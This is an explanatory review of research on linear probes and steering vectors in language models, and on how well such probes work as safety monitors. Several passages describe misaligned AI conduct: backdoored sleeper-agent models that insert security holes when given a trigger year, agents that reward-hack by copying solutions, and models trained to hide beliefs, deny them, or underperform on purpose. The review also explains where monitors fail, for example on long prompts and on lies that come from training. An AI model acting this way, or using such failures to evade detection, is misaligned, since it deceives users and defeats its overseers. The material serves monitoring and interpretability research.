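Finding a direction from concept labels alone avoids the danger of searching for a desired effect. But training sets a linear probe's weights to separate the examples, and the resulting direction can differ from the one along which the concept changes the activation. If moving the activation along the probe direction, or removing that direction, leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use the concept.

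### Reading a signal through noise

Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n,

where s is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and n is noise that has nothing to do with the concept and equals either 0.4 or −0.4. Changing the concept moves only h₁. The two classes have average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of class means points along (1, 0).

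The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own, but it shows the noise in the first. Subtracting it gives h₁ − h₂ = s exactly, whereas h₁ alone varies between 0.6 and 1.4 when the concept is present. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method that separates the class averages as far as possible relative to the spread within each class, therefore gives the weights (1, −1). Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards (3, −2), which has the widest margin. Both methods put a sizeable negative weight on a coordinate that the concept doesn't affect.

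Haufe and colleagues (2014) gave a formula for getting from the weights that extract a signal, called a filter, to the way the signal appears in the data, called its pattern. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations:

pattern = Σw.

In the example, Σ has rows (1.16, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.16), so the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that Fisher's weights always convert back to the difference of class means in this way. Concept activation vectors are classifier weights, so they are filters too.

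How much the distinction matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation. For example, one network could answer "yes" when h₁ is positive, a second when h₁ − h₂ is positive, and a third when h₁ + h₂ is positive. All three answer correctly for all four possible activations, and their answers change if s changes, so all three use the concept. The table shows how much a push of length 1 raises each network's score.

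| Network's score | Push along the difference of means, (1, 0) | Push along Fisher's weights, (1, −1) | Push along logistic-regression weights, (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

In the third network, a push along Fisher's weights raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum and the prediction stay the same. Removing that direction doesn't change them either. For example, it turns (1.4, 0.4) into (0.9, 0.9), and both pairs sum to 1.8. Both tests come out negative even though the probe is perfect and the network relies on the concept.

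The difference of means has the opposite weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. In toy case A, the network reads sentiment t from the activation (t, c) and ignores the tense c. If tense and sentiment agree in 90 per cent of the reviews, the difference of means for tense is (1.6, 2). A push along it changes t and can flip the answer, although the network does not use tense. Fisher's weights for tense are (0, 1), and a push along them has no effect, as it should. So a failed push along classifier weights is weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, and a successful push along the difference of means is weak evidence that the model uses it, unless the data break the correlations.

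### Truth directions in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction on the language models LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that they gave very different results. They first used patching to find where a model might store whether a statement is true. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" becomes true if Toronto replaces Chicago, so they copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time. Activations at the end of the statement affected whether the model labeled it true or false.

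They then trained probes on those activations, using simple statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, and pushed the activations of unrelated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect of pushing false statements towards "true" is

effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

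An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true statements true.

| Training statements and direction (Marks and Tegmark) | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
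| Number comparisons, logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely or unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely or unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13B model, pushing along the difference of means almost reversed the model's answers, while pushing along the logistic-regression weights for cities had little effect. Someone who tested only the logistic-regression weights would have concluded that the model hardly uses truth. In the 70B model, most of the difference between the two effects disappeared.

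Some of the gap may come from the length of the pushes. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the push would move its own probe's score for the average false statement to the score for the average true one. For the difference of means, that push is the whole distance between the two averages. For any other direction, it is only the part of that distance that lies along the direction, so it is shorter. In the two-coordinate example, the two pushes would be (2, 0) and (1, −1), with lengths of 2 and 1.41.

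The last two rows of the table illustrate the weakness of the difference of means. Those directions came from text with no truth value, which ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. The probes classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but the difference of means still moved the 13B model's answers by more than half of the full amount. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true Spanish statements also tend to be probable (a correlation of 0.95). Moving the answers therefore does not show that a direction represents truth specifically. Marks and Tegmark also note that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

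Sadeghi and Becker made a fairer comparison by holding the side effects constant. They built a continuous family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ,

where δ is the difference of class means, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for noise. For each direction, they read off the effect of a push at the strength that changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by a fixed amount.

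Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For both concepts in all three models, the directions that changed behaviour best lay closer to the difference of means than the directions that read the concept best. They found the same separation in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the intervention used matching texts. They tested only directions calculated from means and covariances, so the results may not carry over exactly to trained logistic-regression probes, which can find different directions.

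### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Researchers sometimes try to learn what a model uses by examining which features a probe weights most. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, of which only a few are active at once:

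h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the given input. The probe's score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all features.

The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe, and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, and the top 200 had 22. Both overlaps are far larger than chance would give, but they are a small minority of the features in each group. The researchers then deleted features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

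| What was removed (Tiwari and colleagues) | Answers flipped, % | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
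| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

With 54 shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe weighted highly and 1 per cent for random features. The difference was much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent.

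Removing the probe direction flips 18 per cent of answers (first row of the table), so the direction does affect the output. But the weights alone don't show which features carry that effect, because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 adds 0.6. Choosing features by the product of activity and alignment, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), recovered nearly all of the direction's effect.

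It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. When the researchers removed 16 of them and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were more "True" answers to change, but they also changed at a higher rate (12 per cent, against 4 per cent of "False" answers). Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues think that removing the features takes away evidence that a statement is true, but features that favoured the word "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

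### A push may be too small

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a much larger gap between reading a concept and driving the prediction. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training each, for 48 combinations. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, logistic-regression probes read the variable that determined the right answer almost perfectly. Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe direction and measured the change in the answer score, which is the model's raw score for a designated answer minus its highest score for any other. For comparison, Xun also added vectors of the same length along random directions.

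In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random pushes. Four of the five exceptions occurred in the first 2,000 steps and moved the answer the wrong way. The fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, moved it the right way, but the effect had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 tests. Repeating the test on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model, gave weaker results in the same direction.

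The early and late results need different explanations. At step 1,000 the 12-billion-parameter model could hardly do the tasks, so a push had little relevant behaviour to change. Its answer score was higher for a positive example than for a negative one only 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Earlier work on Pythia had also found that these models encode a subject's number before they use it well. By the end of training that figure had risen from 52 to 91 per cent, so the failure of the later pushes is more surprising.

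But those later pushes were probably too small. Xun also measured the typical size of an activation's component along the probe direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the same push was 26 times the typical component early on and less than half of it later. If the two classes sit at roughly 2.16 and −2.16, moving an activation from one to the other takes a push of more than 4. Xun argues that the size of the push is not the problem because the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, but doesn't list the strengths.

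In the largest model, a random push of length 1 typically changed the answer score by 0.033, which alters the odds between two candidate answers by about 3 per cent. The largest effect of the probe direction in any model was 0.016, about half as much. A push this short evidently has little effect in any direction, so these results can't establish that the model doesn't use the probe's direction in particular.

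*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used much longer pushes, up to a quarter of the average activation's length. In the language model Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one along a direction for answer correctness changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Five other models also showed an effect specific to the learned direction. These results show why a study should report the size of a push relative to the activation, but they don't refute Xun's findings because the experiments used finished models and a different concept.

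The effect of adding a vector may not be proportional to the strength at which it is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Adding together two vectors that each steered towards one task could also steer the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, so probe directions may not behave as strangely. But finding no effect at a few strengths doesn't rule out an effect at others.

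Another study of Pythia gives some evidence that the models do depend on directions that probes find. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two of the smaller models for twelve properties of words, such as part of speech, at 19 points in training. They then calculated the gradient of the next-word prediction loss with respect to the activation and measured the share of the squared gradient that falls within the probe's directions. If those directions make up 1 per cent of the dimensions but receive 4 per cent of the squared gradient, their share is four times what random directions would get. To control for memorised words, they took the logarithm of this result and of the result for probes trained on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, then subtracted the second from the first.

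In the 1-billion-parameter model, the remainder was positive in 90 per cent of the combinations of layer and checkpoint from step 64 onwards. For most properties, the first peak also came at or before the point where probe performance improved fastest. If the models began to use information only long after encoding it, one would expect the peak to come later. The measure has limits as evidence of use, because a gradient describes tiny changes, as with TCAV, and squaring it discards the sign. A direction may therefore matter on every input without consistently favouring any particular answer. The study also covers different concepts from Xun's.

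### When the prompt changes the direction

A probe direction may also fail to drive an answer because the researcher found it with one kind of prompt and tested it with another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for the same factual task had almost perpendicular directions depending on whether the prompt included instructions. Probes trained without instructions often did worse on prompts that had them, even when the instruction was simply to judge whether a statement is correct. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness also depend on which persona the model has adopted, so a probe or steering vector from the default assistant may work less well with other personas.

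Two probes' weights can be almost perpendicular even if the concept itself hasn't moved, because weights also depend on the noise. Suppose the concept still raises only the first coordinate, h₁ = s + n, where n is noise, but n/3 also appears in the second coordinate with one prompt and in the third with another. The weights that cancel the noise are (1, −3, 0) for the first prompt and (1, 0, −3) for the second. Their cosine similarity is only 0.1, although the difference between class means is the same for both prompts. On the other prompt, each probe would fail to cancel the noise, so its score would be s + n instead of s. It would still classify every example correctly with noise of 0.4, but would make mistakes with noise above 1. To find out whether the concept has moved, researchers should therefore compare the class means as well as the weights.

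A working probe gives true statements a higher average score than false ones. If the probe for a second prompt points the opposite way, the two averages must have swapped places along that line, which noise cannot explain. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that when any of 156 system prompts told a model to lie, the factuality directions with and without the instruction were aligned at some layers and opposite at others. Instructions to agree with the user (sycophancy) had a similar effect, but the study found no consistent change for hallucination. One possible explanation is that later layers increasingly encode the answer the model is about to give, which is the reverse of the truth when the model is told to lie. A push towards "true" along the original direction could then have the opposite of the intended effect.

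In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models accepted 41 to 89 per cent of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. The truth probes shifted with the answers, scoring these falsehoods as more true.

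Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent, so the persona does not seem to change the model's answers mainly by changing what the model represents as true. If the persona had raised acceptance from 5 to 65 per cent, for example, a 13 per cent reduction would bring it down to about 57 per cent. A second probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences. Ghosh used only linear probes, and is fairly confident that the effect is real but less certain of the mechanism.

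### Unused, or used through another direction

When a probe succeeds but an intervention on its direction fails, either the model doesn't use the concept or it uses the concept through a direction that the probe missed. Patching the whole activation between two inputs that differ only in the concept can distinguish these cases. If the output stays the same, the model doesn't use the concept at that place in the network, whatever direction encodes it. If the output changes, the model uses something that differs between the inputs, and the probe direction may be the wrong one. In the third toy network, replacing (−0.6, 0.4) with (1.4, 0.4) changes the score from −0.2 to 1.8 and flips the answer, although a push along Fisher's weights has no effect.

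For LLaMA-2-13B, the second explanation fits better. Patching the end of the statement changed the model's answers, and so did pushing along the difference of means, but pushing along the logistic-regression direction had little effect. It is still uncertain whether the model uses truth itself or something that usually accompanies it. Xun's results do not favour either explanation for the later checkpoints, because the pushes were short and the study tested only classifier weights.

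Ghosh's results could be explained in two ways. Ghosh's own interpretation is that the persona changes the answer and the truth reading by separate routes, so the truth directions predict the answer but have little to do with producing it. The model could also still be using its representation of truth, because linear removal can leave a non-linear trace or a copy at another word. The small effects at two different positions make the first explanation more likely but don't rule out the second.

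The evidence that a model doesn't use a concept is stronger when its output doesn't follow the concept. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gave language models evidence about cause and effect that contradicted common sense. A probe's reading of the activations still matched the answer the evidence supported, but the model's yes-or-no answer became weak or misleading. Moving the activations along the probe direction did not flip the answer. We don't need to assume that the model uses the concept through another, undiscovered direction to explain this, because its answers on these inputs don't track the concept.

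Other probe directions do affect behaviour. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes a difference-of-means direction that both detects deceptive answers and shifts a model towards honest ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied prompt cues, such as a user's stated opinion, that mislead a model into changing its answer. For every bias and model family it tested, it found a direction that predicted the bias on datasets not used to find it. Pushing along these directions reversed 7 to 20 per cent of the changed answers, while random pushes of the same strength reversed fewer than 5 per cent. Most of the changed answers still did not reverse, so even a direction with a clear causal effect may carry only part of what the model uses.

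## What makes a probing result actionable, and whether detection requires use

Erasure, patching and steering test whether a model uses a concept. An engineer who only needs a warning that a model is about to misbehave may not need to know this. A probe that reliably predicts the misbehaviour could be enough, even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. This depends on what the engineer does with the prediction and how closely the model's real inputs resemble those used to test the probe.

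### A definition, and a demand for comparison

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls research on a model's workings actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An insight may be a finding, an explanation or a method, and an action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Suppose a probe shows that a concept is easiest to read at layer 20. This result is actionable if a company starts screening requests with the probe and would not otherwise have screened them in the same way, but not if its only effect is that the next probing study also uses layer 20.

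Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, while exact instructions with implementation details score high. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps, from none for an untried idea to systematic evidence of a better outcome.

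They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. If a steering vector makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, the researchers should check whether a carefully worded prompt or a little fine-tuning (further training) does the same, since neither requires knowing the model's internals. They call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve". The comparison with ordinary alternatives matters because on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. For a detector, the natural alternative is a second language model that checks the text for the same behaviour.

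### Chess concepts, from discovery to teaching

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) scored low on both dimensions. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on a version of AlphaZero that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The probes tested for concepts that human players use, such as whether a king is in check or how freely the pieces can move. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. The network had therefore come to encode human concepts without seeing a human game. McGrath and colleagues proposed no action based on this finding, and they acknowledged that their method shows correlation, not causation. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

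Five of the same researchers took up that question in a later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The team looked for concepts that human players do not already have. They took the continuation of a game that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse ones, recorded the activations along each, and looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that scored the preferred continuation higher at every step. Nobody labels a concept in this procedure, so the vectors are not concept probes in the strict sense, but they are directions in activation space that score a position as a linear probe would.

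Most of the vectors were not useful for teaching. Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted each vector and used them to train an early version of AlphaZero. Before training, this student had agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They then tested the student on other positions that fitted the same vector. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the remaining concepts, students learned faster from the selected positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

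Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles built on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though the one with the best initial score went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

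Orgad and colleagues put this study in their top category on both dimensions. The action is concrete, but the validation is weaker than that rating suggests. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and accept that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The study compared the student networks with a group trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. They might have improved as much after studying AlphaZero's solutions to a dozen or so unrelated puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the study did not measure whether anyone played better chess.

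Teaching the grandmasters did not require showing that AlphaZero uses the vectors. Each vector picked out positions that belong together, and the moves the grandmasters studied came from AlphaZero's own search. The puzzles could still have taught AlphaZero's plan even if a vector was only correlated with whatever led AlphaZero to it.

The two chess studies also bear on an objection to the standard itself. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. The 2022 study was done without a use in mind and led to one within three years, though a single success picked with hindsight is weak evidence of how often such work proves useful. But Orgad and colleagues want the field to track whether its findings ever become useful, and do not require every study to be useful at once. They note that most citations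 of interpretability papers do not credit them with changing how anyone trains, builds or evaluates a model.

### What a probe is good for on its own

Barez and colleagues are stricter, arguing that probing alone generally gives no "actionable mechanistic understanding" because it does not show what the model does with the information the probe finds. They sort the uses of probing as follows.

| Appropriate uses (Barez and colleagues) | Inappropriate uses |
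|---|---|
| Establishing that a model encodes a concept | Claiming that the model uses the concept |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode it | Concluding from low accuracy that the model does not encode it |
| Auditing a model for sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism |
| Forming hypotheses for causal tests | Treating a probe's result as support for a causal hypothesis |
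| Early detection, or triage before closer analysis | Judging whether a model is safe or aligned |

The two positions are compatible, and Fazl Barez is an author of both papers. Orgad and colleagues ask whether a result changed a decision, and a good alarm can change one without explaining anything. The last row of the table distinguishes between a probe that fires and one that doesn't. A probe that fires gives someone a reason to look more closely, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent looking. Declaring a model safe because the probe didn't fire requires confidence that it would have fired if the model were unsafe, which is much harder to establish.

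### Detectors that work without a causal test

Barez and colleagues' example of a proper use is Anthropic's 2024 experiment, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which examined language models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The probe's training data contained neither the cue nor any code. One version used two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the model's activation on one text from its activation on the other to get the probe direction. They then scored new prompts along that direction, using the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

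The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On the original model, without the sleeper-agent training, the same method found no difference between the prompts. The probe also did more than detect the year, because changing the year hardly moved the score on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved well in either year.

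Further checks made the result look less remarkable. Directions from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. Finding that random direction requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, so it is not a practical alternative, but its success shows how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt were. At some layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was the largest single source of variation among the activations for coding questions. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had built the behaviour in, and that models which became deceptive by themselves might show no such signal. On Orgad and colleagues' dimensions, the proposed action is concrete, but it was tested only on models made for the purpose.

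*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies misbehaviour that the researchers did not introduce themselves. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. The researchers calculated the probe direction as a difference of means from simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction represents, they looked for the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another a program that cheated by hiding information for itself in an image.

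These passages make it less likely that the direction merely picks up a quirk of the synthetic code. But they are texts about cheating, and a monitor has to recognise cheating by the model itself. Goodfire reports that its probes also catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The value of this depends on the share of honest runs that the probes flag, since a monitor that flagged every run would catch those cases too. The probes' lower cost is clearer, because they reuse activations that the agent has already computed, whereas Goodfire describes having a second model judge every run as slow and prohibitively expensive.

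### Probes in working systems

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public version of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts labelled real attack requests and harmless security questions that resemble them, such as how a famous breach happened. For comparison, the researchers prompted Gemini models to classify the same requests. The table gives error rates on test data that differed in kind from the training data.

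| Error rate, % (Kramár and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
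| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 |

The linear probe missed about one short attack in seven and nearly every attack in a very long prompt, because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If each word of an attack scores 5 and each harmless word scores −1, a prompt with 100 words of each kind averages 2, and the probe flags it. With another 900,000 words of harmless computer code, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack, even though each attack word still scores 5. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes the highest, so the length of the prompt matters much less. Relying on the highest scores can also cause false alarms. One design that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

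The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini. Sending 8 per cent of requests to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A second check is needed because most of the probe's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 requests would contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 700 ordinary prompts, so only about one alarm in nine would be genuine.

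A newer probe outperformed the language model its developers compared it with. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next, on the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. They used more than a million labelled chunks of recorded agent sessions. At a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in the calibration data, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, against 72.7 per cent for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users. A language model supplied the labels, so the detection rates measure agreement with its reading of the developers' policy. They tested the probe on Beam,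 and how well the design would work on other companies' systems remains open.

Both projects compare their probes with an ordinary baseline, and the Gemini probes led to a product decision, so they score high on both of Orgad and colleagues' dimensions. Neither needed evidence that the model uses the concept. Whether a request is an attack depends on its text and the policy applied to it, so the label would be the same even if the model did not use the concept at all. In the old dispute about powerful probes, Hewitt and Liang worried that a flexible probe might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the activations. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to stop attacks, as long as the probe takes little compute and remains accurate on new requests.

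### Lies that come from training

Lying is a different kind of target, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement made by a model that believes the opposite. They first instructed 31 open models, from 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, either to lie or to be honest about trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under neutral instructions.

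Two of their four detectors were activation probes. The first, the Apollo probe, averages its score over the words of the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed it in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. The second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation at the point where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third detector, which does not use activations, classifies the model by how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each of 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions put to it after the answer. The fourth is another language model, which reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. On lies by request, all four detectors did better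 on more capable models.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. Some believed that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, but denied knowing. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. One model, asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. In the better set of gender models, the belief showed in 78 per cent of such tasks.

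The next table compares the detectors on lies told on request and on the trained models' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets pass, so random guessing would score 0.50 on average.

| Detector (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy, lies by request | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies by request | AUROC, trained lies |
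|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained new probes for every model, so outdated probes don't explain the drop. Part of it seems to come from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary instructions and answers. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is barely above chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that a lie still scored higher than an honest answer about three times in four. A better threshold would improve the accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.75 is still far too low for a reliable lie detector.

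Cooney and colleagues then tested whether the training or the type of lie was the cause by giving the original, untrained models written instructions to behave like the gender models. The Apollo probe was near chance on these too, so it had trouble with this type of lie whether or not it came from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed models, which suggests that the training weakened it.

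The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The trained models all come from two closely related Qwen models, and they learned their secrets by imitating a model that was following written instructions. Deception that arises in some other way could be easier or harder to detect.

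Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to anything that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible but the strong one well out of reach, and conclude that current lie detectors cannot support such claims. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for triage but reject them as proof of safety in their table.

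### Why use might matter when conditions change

Whether the model uses the concept matters again for the strong hope, because a detector that relies on a correlate works only while the correlate and the behaviour occur together. They can stop occurring together under distribution shift, when the inputs or the model change in a way that the training data did not cover.

A lie detector might actually be responding to an instruction to lie. On lies told by request, such a detector could catch 95 per cent of lies and flag 5 per cent of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. A model that lies because of its training receives no such instruction, so the detector flags about 5 per cent of its lies and 5 per cent of its honest answers, and balanced accuracy falls to (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.50. The results on requested lies would not reveal this failure. A different detector might read a step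 on which the lie depends, such as a comparison between the answer that the model takes to be true and the one it is about to give. If the model cannot produce the lie without that step, the detector can read the step in every lie, whatever prompted it.

It is reasonable to want evidence that a model uses the concept a probe finds, but this evidence guarantees less about detection than it seems to. The model may have more than one way to produce the same output. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to deny something might learn the denial as a reflex, without representing it as false. By their definition the model would not be lying, but the user would be just as misinformed and the detector would not flag the denial. A causal test on trivia questions also does not show that the model uses the same direction when it hides a goal. False alarms are possible even when the model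 does use the direction, because it could rely on it both when it lies and when it summarises a novel about a liar.

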